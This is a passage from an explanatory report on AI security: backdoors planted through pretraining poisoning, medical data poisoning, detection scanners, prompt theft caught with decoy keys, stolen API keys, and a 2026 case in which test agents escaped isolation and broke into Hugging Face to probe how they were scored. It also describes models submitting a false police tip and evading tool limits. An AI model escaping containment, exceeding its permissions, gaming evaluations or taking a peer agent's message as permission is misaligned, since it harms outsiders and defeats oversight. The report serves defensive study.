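Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor planted in web text survives the later training, which the 2025 team hadn't done. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which up to 0.1% were poisoned. They then turned the models into command-line agents using only clean data. When the trigger appeared, the backdoored agent was supposed to issue a command that would download and run an attacker's program.

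The backdoor survived. With a trigger made of ordinary text that might already be on the victim's computer, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of the test requests, and the smallest model did so for 13.1%. The largest model's rate for a single try would be lower, but it must average at least about 8% to produce the 92.7% figure. With an unusual trigger that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it, even the largest model's 32-try rate was only 10.5%.

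The main runs used 100 million poisoned tokens (0.1% of 100 billion), about 240 times the 420,000 in the 2025 experiment. The team also tried lower rates, and at 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, the largest model still sometimes issued the command. That is close to the amount in Souly's 250 documents, so small quantities may be enough for harmful behaviour too. The evidence is weak because the team trained the models at these lower rates only once.

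It is now more plausible than it was in 2025 that corrupted training data could make a model do real damage rather than just produce nonsense, at least for small models. These experiments didn't test whether corrupted pages would get past a commercial developer's filters, and commercial models are much larger and go through much more training afterwards. Attacks succeeded more often as models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, which suggests that larger size won't protect a model, but three sizes are too few to extrapolate from with much confidence.

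The last condition is the easiest for a company to control. A malicious command does nothing if the agent runs in a sandbox that blocks unknown addresses and holds no credentials. The company can check this without a poisoned model by using the harmless program that tests an agent's sandbox. This matters to anyone who fine-tunes or downloads a model for programming, because Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and model files can make coding agents run malicious code.

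### Medical errors that ordinary benchmarks missed

Some poisoning needs no trigger. In January 2025, Alber and colleagues published a study on false medical claims in training data in Nature Medicine. They simulated an attack by placing such claims in a popular training set, according to PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from a US health agency. NYU Langone, the hospital where some of the researchers work, identifies the training set as the Pile, a large public collection of text.

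The misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review that summarises the results, reports that harmful completions rose by 4.8%. It doesn't give the rate before the attack or say whether the rise is relative or in percentage points. From a starting rate of 10%, a relative rise would give about 10.5% and a percentage-point rise would give 14.8%. NYU Langone calls the increase in risk significant. It also names GPT-4 and Llama 2 as targets, which is doubtful, because a simulated attack on the Pile couldn't change models that other companies had already trained.

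The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the usual benchmarks, probably because a benchmark covers a wide subject and has few or no questions about any particular false claim. A hospital choosing between a clean model and a poisoned one by their benchmark scores would have had no reason to reject the poisoned one.

The researchers proposed checking the answers instead. Their program compares medical statements in a model's output with a knowledge graph, a database of accepted relationships such as which drug treats which disease. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was 85.7%. Together, these figures imply that about 80% of its alarms were correct. (The review gives 81.3%, which doesn't quite fit the other two numbers.)

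In a batch of answers that includes 100 harmful ones, the program would catch about 92, miss about 8, and also flag about 23 harmless answers. If harmful answers are rarer in a hospital than they were in the test, false alarms will make up a larger share of the answers it flags. The program also can't judge a claim about a treatment that is missing from its database. But it is useful against the model's own mistakes as well as poisoning, because it checks for both in the same way.

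### Training data, documents, memory and the model file

People often use "poisoning" for several kinds of damage that need different repairs. An intruder at the insurance company from the first section might alter any of these:

| What the intruder alters | Who could do it | How long the damage lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Someone who publishes on a site the developer copies, or can write to the developer's or a supplier's files | Until someone replaces every model trained on it |
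| Documents the assistant looks up | Anyone who can upload or edit a document, including an intruder with an ordinary employee's login | Until the owner removes the text from the store, its index and any saved copies |
| An agent's stored memory | Someone whose text the agent reads and saves, or an intruder who can edit the memory file | Across later conversations, until someone deletes the entry |
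| The model file | An insider, the file's publisher or an intruder on the server that holds it | Until the owner restores a verified copy |

An altered document can affect the next answer, but altered training data has no effect until the developer next trains a model. That could be months after the intruder has left and after the company has deleted the relevant logs. An altered system prompt, which was the danger at McKinsey's Lilli, is easier to fix because it is a short text that the owner can read in full.

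Changing the model file directly requires more access but no training data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes an experiment in which researchers planted false medical facts in a model by changing 1.1% of its weights. They tested 1,025 such facts, and the model maintained its performance on other biomedical tasks.

Real attacks on the text an AI system looks up are easier to find than real attacks on its training data. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that people coordinating false posts once got the AI search summary of DuckDuckGo, a search engine, to say that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search summary draws on pages it has just looked up, so the false posts probably reached it that way, although AdNews presents the incident as poisoning of language models. If so, removing or ignoring the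 posts would have been enough to correct the summary.

None of the experiments and reviews discussed here documents a case in which an outsider poisoned a commercial model's training data and harmed its users. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because a well-made backdoor would be hard to notice. Still, a company with limited time should probably start by checking the documents its AI software reads. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* similarly judges that, for tools that retrieve documents or act as agents, instructions hidden in the material they read are often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data.

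To test how an assistant handles the documents it looks up, OWASP recommends adding a test document through a route an attacker could use, such as a shared folder or a wiki, and measuring whether the assistant's answers change. Testers also give a document a false author or date to see whether the system relies on it more. To test memory, a tester can send the agent a harmless false statement, such as a wrong office address, then start a new conversation to see whether the agent still treats it as true.

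### Records, test sets and signatures

Testing the model itself is harder. Testers can start with the data's provenance, a record of each item's source, collection date and fingerprint. The tests for lock files and software inventories also work here. The training process should reject an altered file, and the team should be able to name every model trained on a given website's pages.

Such records reveal changes made after collection, but not whether a page was already malicious when the developer copied it. Reading all the data instead is unrealistic. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review of risks in health care, calls screening by medical experts impractical and prohibitively expensive at this scale.

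The next option is to test the model on a trusted test set, meaning questions whose correct answers the owner already knows. OWASP recommends this to detect whether poisoning has permanently changed a model. It works best against broad damage. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. Without the trigger, poisoned models issued the malicious command in at most 0.06% of samples, so they would almost certainly have passed an ordinary test set.

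A more useful set includes questions whose answers an attacker would want to change. For a hospital, these might cover drug doses and warnings about dangerous combinations. The hospital should keep the questions private, because anyone who knows them can train a model to answer just those questions correctly. Even then, the set can't reveal a backdoor unless one of the questions contains its trigger.

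File signatures and fingerprints would reveal the 1.1% change to a model's weights if someone made it after the publisher signed the file, but they would not reveal poison already in the file when it was signed, as with LiteLLM's October release.

### Searches for hidden backdoors

Other tests look for traces that poisoning leaves in a model. In February 2026, Microsoft released a scanner for models whose files are available (Microsoft, 2026). Models often memorise some of their training data, and Microsoft found that backdoored models often leak the examples that created the backdoor. The scanner gets the model to produce memorised text, picks out phrases that might be triggers and tries them. It then looks for signs such as the model concentrating on the phrase and ignoring the rest of the request. Often it needs only part of the trigger.

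*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models tested, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 21%, by the calculation used earlier for failed attacks. Microsoft says the scanner works less well when a trigger leads to varied output, such as different pieces of insecure code.

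Later tests found bigger gaps. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, ran Microsoft's scanner on 18 models whose poisoning had no trigger phrase and was tied to a task, such as writing verse. It flagged none of them, and it found only two of four models that did have a trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea that poisoned models leak their training data. Only 1 of 512 texts that one backdoored model wrote without a prompt had anything to do with its backdoor. This may be too harsh a test of Microsoft's scanner, which uses special prompts to bring out memorised text.

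Sun and colleagues built a test for the poisoning that the scanner missed. It compares a fine-tuned model with the original version and finds the three tasks on which their predictions differ most. It then looks for words that appear repeatedly in the fine-tuned model's answers but never in the original's. One poisoned model, for example, mentioned Guatemala in 87% of its verses.

The test identified the right task for 56 of 108 poisoned models. Many of the others had barely learned the intended behaviour, and the test identified 45 of the 53 attacks that worked at least 60% of the time. It flagged 1 of 30 clean models, because that model often wrote "make sure" when summarising conversations. The test's weak point is its reliance on a list of tasks. When the team removed the poisoned task from the list, the test passed 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. It also missed an attack that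 varied its wording among five alternatives.

A third approach compares models' weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a test that at first flagged two of six clean models because their developers had trained them at a different speed. After a correction, it flagged none of the six and still found every backdoored model in that trial. But for one family of models, the alarm threshold is based on a single clean example.

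| Test | What it needs | Poisoned models found | Clean models flagged | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | The model file | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 | Poisoning without a trigger phrase |
| *Localize-and-Detect* | Answers and word probabilities from the model and its original version | 56 of 108 (45 of 53 successful attacks) | 1 of 30 | Tasks not on the list, varied wording |
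| Comparison of weights, corrected | The weights, plus clean models for reference | All in one trial | 0 of 6 | Not established for other ways of training |

Even a fairly low rate of false alarms is a problem if poisoned models are rare. Suppose a company screens 1,000 downloaded models, of which 10 are poisoned. At the rates Sun and colleagues found for successful attacks, the test would catch 8 or 9 of the poisoned models and wrongly flag about 33 clean ones. Four out of five alarms would be false, so the company would need a second check before accusing a supplier or throwing a model away.

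A company that rents its model can't run either test that needs the weights. It may be able to use the method of Sun and colleagues if the provider supplies word probabilities and keeps the original version available. Otherwise it has to ask which tests the developer ran, and limit what the model can do.

### Recovering from corrupted data

AI News points out that Microsoft's scanner doesn't repair models, so the main remedy for a flagged model is to discard it. A company that downloaded the model can choose another. A developer can go back to a version saved before the poisoned data entered training, remove that data and repeat the later stages. This requires saved versions and records showing when the data arrived. Without them, the developer may have to restart training from the beginning.

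Further training on clean data is cheaper but unreliable. Souly and colleagues found that it slowly weakened a backdoor, at a pace that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed into the training. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) tested repairs on a retrieval model, the smaller model that picks out documents for an assistant. After up to 30 passes of clean training, the model still performed very differently with and without the trigger. The researchers also planted a second backdoor and trained it away, hoping this would also remove the original, but the original remained.

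Removing the part of a model that recognises a trigger may not work either. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with a harmless backdoor that made them switch from English to French or German. Some internal features identified the trigger almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the switch. Disabling certain other features did suppress it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a specialised form of training that improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger, but this training doesn't guarantee that a model is clean afterwards.

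Documents and memory are easier to restore if the owner keeps dated backups. The team establishes when the intruder got in, then restores a version from before that date and adds later legitimate changes after checking them. OWASP tells testers to confirm that a deleted or corrected document also disappears from the search index and from any cache, a store of recent results kept to save time. The owner also has to find the people who received answers based on the false text, since restoring the data doesn't correct a letter already sent to a customer.

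A team can practise most of this on a replica. A tester places one harmless false fact in a document and another in an agent's memory, lets the system run for a week and then reports a breach without saying what changed. The team has to find and remove both facts and list the answers they affected. The tester then asks the same questions in new conversations, from several accounts. If either fact reappears, a copy has survived, often in a summary the agent wrote for itself.

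## Stolen keys and leaked prompts: what intruders do with access to AI services

An intruder can also profit from an AI service without changing its data or model. Prompts often contain passwords, contracts and private questions, and a stolen key lets someone run a model at the key owner's expense. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how the industrial security company Dragos planted fake secrets in about two million prompts to AI services, then watched for anyone who used the secrets.

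Many of the prompts went to inference providers, companies that run models on their own servers and charge others for using them. Customers often reach these providers through a router such as OpenRouter, which passes each prompt to one of many providers. A single prompt may therefore go through several companies, and each can read it.

### How a decoy reveals a leak

Dragos used canary tokens, decoy secrets that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. They are named after the canaries that miners took underground to warn them of gas.

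Suppose the insurer wants to know whether anyone reads what its assistant sends to a provider. A tester opens an empty account with AWS, Amazon's cloud service, and creates a working key for it. The key gives access to nothing of value, and the account records every attempt to use it. The tester puts the key in one prompt, perhaps inside a file for the model to summarise, and writes down the time, provider, model and privacy setting. Then she sends the prompt as an ordinary customer. If someone tries the key a week later, she can look up the only prompt that contained it. A unique web link works much the same way, because the tester's server records each visit.

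KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* explains that Dragos also used links and error messages to work out which systems a request passed through. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes, and several hundred included a system it couldn't identify.

### Thefts, resellers and a privacy setting

The tests ran from July to November 2026. *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that intruders had broken into three providers, the first in mid-July, and that none of the three knew until Dragos told them. The largest theft came in late October, when Dragos sent one provider a couple of hundred keys, one per request, during a few short periods, and the thief took them all. If there were exactly 200 keys, the calculation used earlier for failed attacks gives an upper bound of about 1.5% on the share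 of requests the thief missed. The thief almost certainly copied real customers' requests too, unless the planted ones stood out.

Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the thief was copying requests as they arrived, though KBY Technologies notes that this has not been confirmed. If Dragos is right, Zero Data Retention couldn't have protected those requests, because under that setting a provider promises not to store a prompt after answering it. In the other two breaches, the thieves took some requests that had this setting on.

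Other leaks didn't require a break-in. On a marketplace for access to AI models, some sellers offered the lowest prices and logged what customers sent. Someone on a home internet connection in France took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in with them. One routing service passed some of its customers' requests to the marketplace without telling them, though its operator says it has stopped. A seller also added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt, which could alter the answers much as an edited system prompt would.

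Dragos also found that a Chinese AI laboratory had opened the links planted in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. For requests marked "no data collection" or Zero Data Retention, the share was about two-thirds, so there is no sign that the settings helped. The laboratory also opened links in prompts sent to American companies that resell its models, so choosing an American host didn't prevent this.

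### What a used decoy proves

When someone uses a decoy, the tester knows which prompt its secret leaked from, but not necessarily who took the secret, at which company, or why. A used key is stronger evidence than a visited link, because software often opens links automatically, for example to check them for malware, while it is hard to think of an innocent reason to log in with a stranger's cloud key.

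The Chinese laboratory's visits illustrate the difficulty. Dragos's report didn't name the laboratory, but The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Dragos identified it as MiniMax. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) summarises MiniMax's explanation, given on 24 November, that its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests, logged them and opened some automatically. MiniMax says it has deleted the links and turned this process off on the routes it has confirmed. It found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or answers had reached third parties.

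That could explain the automatic visits, but someone also posted one link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt. Within two minutes, people opened it on six devices in Beijing and Shanghai. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, and concludes that whoever posted it was reading a stored copy of the full prompt. This doesn't quite follow if the provider was MiniMax, because an employee investigating Dragos's complaint could have found the complete link in the security log and shown it to colleagues. Even so, storing links from requests marked Zero Data Retention breaks that promise, and a stranger may need only a private link to open a document.

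At least three providers were breached, but there may be more, because an unused decoy proves much less than a used one. Some thieves want trade secrets and ignore keys, and others wait before trying what they have taken. One large American provider was still visiting a planted link more than two months after the request.

OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that the company removed three providers and withdrew Zero Data Retention status from 125 endpoints, some of them only as a precaution. OpenRouter found no breach of its own systems and plans to run tests like Dragos's continually. Neither company has said whether the three providers OpenRouter removed are the three that Dragos found.

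Together AI, another inference provider, published its own account on 21 November. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company's coding agent put a credential in a public repository. The credential gave access to a private collection of customers' prompts that Together had saved for software testing. An outsider downloaded the prompts, including five decoys that security researchers had planted. TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* adds that the outsider tried secrets from the prompts. The decoys worked even though the leak came from a copy made for testing, which customers might not have known about.

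### Reselling access to make prohibited images

A stolen key to an AI service can be sold. In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that people were using its customers' keys to produce illicit content, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. Microsoft sued ten people that December in a federal court in Virginia. It named four of them, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, in an amended complaint described in its *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025). Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139.

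Microsoft alleges that a group called Storm-2139 collected keys that customers had left publicly exposed, then used them to get into AI services. According to the *Storm-2139* entry in Malpedia, a German catalogue of cyber threats, the group bypassed an image model's safeguards and resold access. Buyers could make sexual images of people without their consent. The group may also have relied on Google's services, since Microsoft's complaint mentions what appear to be stolen Google keys.

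If a thief uses a company's stolen key to generate prohibited images, the provider's records can link those images to the company's account, even if the company did nothing wrong after losing the key. The provider might suspend the account before it works out who made the images. Testing how well the company's own assistant refuses such requests doesn't help, because the thief sends them straight to the provider, bypassing the assistant.

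More recent thieves have worked quickly. The security researcher hrbrmstr helps run decoy web servers whose settings files appear to contain cloud keys. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) reports that six rented machines stole 53 of these keys over six days in August and September. The thief tried each key within ten seconds on the cheapest model in Amazon's AI service, presumably to test it without spending enough to attract attention. The thief in Dragos's largest case also tried to turn on Amazon's AI models, so a key leaked from one AI service may be used to pay for another.

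Some thieves use stolen logins instead of keys to get into AI accounts. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* examines a market in these logins, which malware collects from users' computers. Other intruders attack the server. The security company Sekoia set up a decoy server for building AI applications, and an intruder stole its credentials and tried to misuse its agent.

### Private conversations and extortion

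Access to an account or a provider's server can also reveal what other people have asked. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that a breach at Fireworks AI exposed some conversations from Notion, a popular program for notes and documents. Fireworks is an inference provider, and Notion's users may never have heard of it.

In the same month, an intruder got into NEAR AI, which sells private use of AI models, through a flaw in the free software it uses to run them. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says the intruder took account details for about 100 users and the chat histories, settings and logs of 18 agents. On 8 November the intruder could also have watched requests as the server processed them, including those in the company's confidential mode. NEAR AI found no sign that anyone had opened the conversations stored in its older chat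 product. This is another case where a promise about storage doesn't cover what someone can see while the server is processing a request.

Stolen conversations would be useful for extortion, since people ask chatbots about illness, debts and legal trouble. The clearest example so far is the Mercor case, but that data came from the company's own systems, not from an AI provider. The thieves that Dragos caught were using keys and passwords. This finding is partly a result of the method, because decoy keys attract people who want keys.

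### What a stolen key might cost

PromptRiskDB, a public collection of attacks on AI systems, cites an estimate by the security company Sysdig that misuse of a stolen account could cost its owner up to $46,000 a day. This was a worst case for Claude 2.x, which is now several generations old, so the figure isn't a guide to current prices.

Here is an illustration with an assumed price of $10 per million tokens. The insurer's assistant normally costs $200 a day. A thief resells its key to customers who keep 50 requests running at all times, each producing 100 tokens a second. That makes 18 million tokens an hour:

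18 × $10 = $180 an hour, or $4,320 a day.

| When the insurer cancels the key | Extra cost |
|---|---|
| After 20 minutes | $60 |
| On Monday at 9:00, after a theft on Friday at 18:00 | $11,340 |
| When the bill arrives after 30 days | $129,600 |

A spending cap limits the loss, but it can put the assistant out of service. With a cap of $400 a day, the thief and the insurer together would reach it in just over two hours, and employees would get no answers until the next day. Giving each application its own key and cap would at least keep the other applications running.

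The cap also has to be set with the provider, because a thief who has the provider's key can bypass a gateway such as LiteLLM and any company-wide budgets it keeps. A tester can check the cap by sending requests directly to the provider with a spare key limited to a few dollars, and noting how much the account has spent when the provider starts refusing them. If the provider updates its totals only every few hours, the real limit could be much higher than the one on the settings page.

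### Alerts and searches for exposed keys

An alert based on cost would miss a thief who sends one cheap request to see whether a key works. It is better to also watch for requests that come from unfamiliar addresses or ask for unfamiliar models. A tester can use a spare key from an outside network to request a model the company never uses, then time how long it takes someone to respond.

None of these measures detects a thief who only reads prompts, because reading adds nothing to the bill. Dragos advises developers to plant decoys in their own prompts and treat any use of one as an incident. The insurer could plant decoys from a test account every week, through each provider and with each privacy setting it relies on. It would need to keep watching old decoys for months.

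Searching for exposed keys can prevent some thefts, and many keys are exposed. GitGuardian counted 1.275 million leaked keys for AI services on GitHub in 2025, up 81% in a year, according to the certification company AI CERTs. Ayrey (2026), in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*, found 221,303 working credentials in public datasets. One gave access to personal information about an estimated 3.7% of the world's population. GitGuardian and Ayrey's company both sell tools for finding leaked secrets, but Ayrey's figure is harder to dismiss because it counts only credentials that still worked.

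A company searching for leaked keys should check its logs, saved prompts and test data as well as its code. At NEAR AI, the logs exposed two customers' keys. A company can test its search tool by hiding a decoy key in each place and seeing which keys the tool finds.

### A timed drill

For Entro's *LLMjacking in the Wild*, researchers leaked working cloud keys with limited permissions on purpose. Strangers first tried the keys after 17 minutes on average, and after 9 minutes at the fastest. Few companies could find and cancel a leaked key that quickly, so a drill in doing so mostly measures how long the misuse would last.

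The tester picks a spare key used by a copy of the assistant and tells whoever is on duty that the key has become public. The tester then measures how long it takes until the provider refuses the old key and the assistant works with a new one. Sunday night is a good time to run this test, because the delay may come from finding someone who is allowed to cancel the key. The team should also record how long the provider keeps accepting the key after someone cancels it.

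An expert quoted in ITPro's *12,000 API keys and passwords were found* recommends replacing permanent keys with credentials that soon expire. In the illustration above, a key that expired after an hour would limit the loss to $180 even if nobody noticed the theft. Expiry wouldn't stop a thief who tries each key within ten seconds, or one who can keep getting new keys from the same place.

Leaked prompts need a second drill, because they may contain secrets other than the provider's keys. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, told customers to treat any secret they had sent to three of those models as exposed. In the drill, the tester names a provider and a two-week period, and the team has to find and replace every password, key and private link the company sent to that provider during that time. The team can't do this if the company keeps no record of its prompts.

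## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026: a security test that harmed others

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Its agents found leaked, working credentials for Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, and used them to break into its servers. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the test.

### The test and the break-in

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a known vulnerability in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full ability before deciding what safeguards they needed, so it tested them without the safeguards it uses in the models it offers customers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from an experimental model that the company never meant to release.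 GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, but this isolation failed. From 8 July, agents exchanged messages and began to look for help on other companies' systems. On 10 July, one of them found Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed on the public web. A day later, agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by its services. Hugging Face later counted five customer datasets among those accessed, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI says the agents also ran code on dozens of servers, took full control of one and obtained credentials for Hugging Face's messaging system. They also copied some private test data into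 a public dataset.

Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models, datasets or software packages. Many companies download models from the platform, so a tampered file could have spread as LiteLLM's malicious versions did.

OpenAI (2026) said in an update to its first announcement that the agents had also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four services besides Hugging Face. In two of the accounts they only read data, but they used the other two to relay traffic or store files.

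### Who noticed, and when

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 4–8 July | Agents cause an outage inside OpenAI, whose security staff make repairs, and hacking tests resume |
| 11 July | Agents run code on Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible |
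| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its part in it |

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first, when the language models it uses to sort security alerts linked several suspicious signals. Its staff then tried to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own servers, and finished in hours what would normally have taken days. A company that plans to use AI in an emergency should therefore check beforehand that it can use its chosen model on such logs.

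Hugging Face closed the flaws the agents had used to get in, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the stolen credentials. The agents had spread through its systems over a weekend, and the company also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

OpenAI's alert came eight days after its agents got into Hugging Face's servers. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 16 July whether the newly announced attack affected OpenAI. Four days later it asked for help in cancelling some Hugging Face credentials it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

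OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the break-in. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how significant the messages seen in May were, so they let the tests resume after repairs that fixed only part of the problem. OpenAI also had a system that monitors what models write as they reason, but wasn't running it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably slightly flattering, because OpenAI has improved its monitoring with hindsight.

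### What the agents were after

The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

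OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so those exchanging messages were a small minority. But of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined it.

OpenAI and Hugging Face both first described the attack as an attempt to get the test's answers. METR concluded that the main aim was to learn how the test was scored. By then, most of the agents involved had already worked out the right flag by cheating. But the published description of ExploitGym mentions a further check on whether an agent used the intended vulnerability. Many of the agents couldn't have used it, because the vulnerability in their task couldn't be exploited. The agents searched Hugging Face for clues about how to pass the check.

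OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check, so the whole attack could not have improved a single score.

METR's explanation fits OpenAI's own figures. Before July, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Guarding the answers more closely would therefore have done little. Removing the impossible tasks and letting agents report one without penalty would have been more useful.

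The investigation had limits. METR had about 1,300 very long records of agents' work and relied on AI to read most of them. OpenAI chose the period to investigate and agreed on the questions with METR. METR didn't examine whether OpenAI's safeguards or repairs were adequate. It took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

### Other tests that reached real systems

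OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. On 30 July the company reported three in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that an outside testing firm had left the internet connection open by mistake, so the models hadn't broken out of anything. The models' instructions said there was no connection, and in one case the made-up target had the same name as a real website.

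In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 in a test that deliberately included internet access.

On 9 October, Anthropic published a further disclosure, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid the limits of its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and called the effects minimal.

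IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, used an online form to send a police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description. It left the name and contact fields blank. A more convincing false tip, which would take no hacking skill to submit, could have wasted detectives' time or brought suspicion on an innocent person.

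Both companies have changed how they test. OpenAI is moving risky work into more isolated environments and tightening internet access. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. It also restricted access to the experimental model and paused some training. Anthropic paused its hacking tests, moved the riskiest to stronger sandboxes and added an automatic check that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person. In October it cut off live web access for all its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

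### Rogue agents or a badly contained test

Klingebiel, a critic quoted in SAN's *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*, argues that saying these agents went rogue, as some people do, shifts the blame to the model when the company should admit that its experiment failed.

A lot supports that objection. OpenAI told the agents to hack, removed their usual safeguards, gave some of them impossible tasks and didn't monitor their reasoning. The agents got into Hugging Face partly by an old-fashioned method, using working credentials that users had left in public. They also didn't behave destructively. Fortune (2026) cites Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that whenever an agent sent a destructive request to a cloud service, it used a setting that only simulates the result. Most of the agents' 17,600 actions failed.

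Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and METR found that they recognised the attack was outside their task. OpenAI describes one agent that paused because it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first one continued. This resembles prompt injection, because the agent accepted a message from an unknown sender as permission to act. Other agents read the same messages and refused to join in, so the setting alone didn't determine how they behaved.

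Anthropic's follow-up tests are also evidence that the setting alone was not to blame. In September, the company reported that its researchers had edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the systems were real, and Claude Mythos 5 still attacked them.

Poor containment explains how the harm reached outsiders better than the agents' behaviour does, and it is the problem testers can most readily correct. The agents' behaviour still matters because it determines how strong the containment has to be. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software. Even so, one per cent of 700 agents would be seven, and a single agent found the exposed credentials.

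### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that it had misled the public about its safety practices and endangered people by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and ignored signs in earlier weeks that agents had escaped (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

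According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had made only 27 of these incidents public. The company also allegedly obstructed the investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with material it had already published.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seems to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. He also said that the company has published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated constructively with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

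Pusateri is right that Anthropic had similar failures, although each incident in Anthropic's September assessment involved a single agent, with no coordination. His reply doesn't settle whether OpenAI took reasonable care. OpenAI admitted in its August account that staff saw warning signs in May and that the monitors weren't running, which helps the state. In the company's favour, it had tested the sandbox beforehand, and the agents got out through flaws nobody had known about. A court has yet to decide whether any of this broke the law.

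The state wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its company. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be

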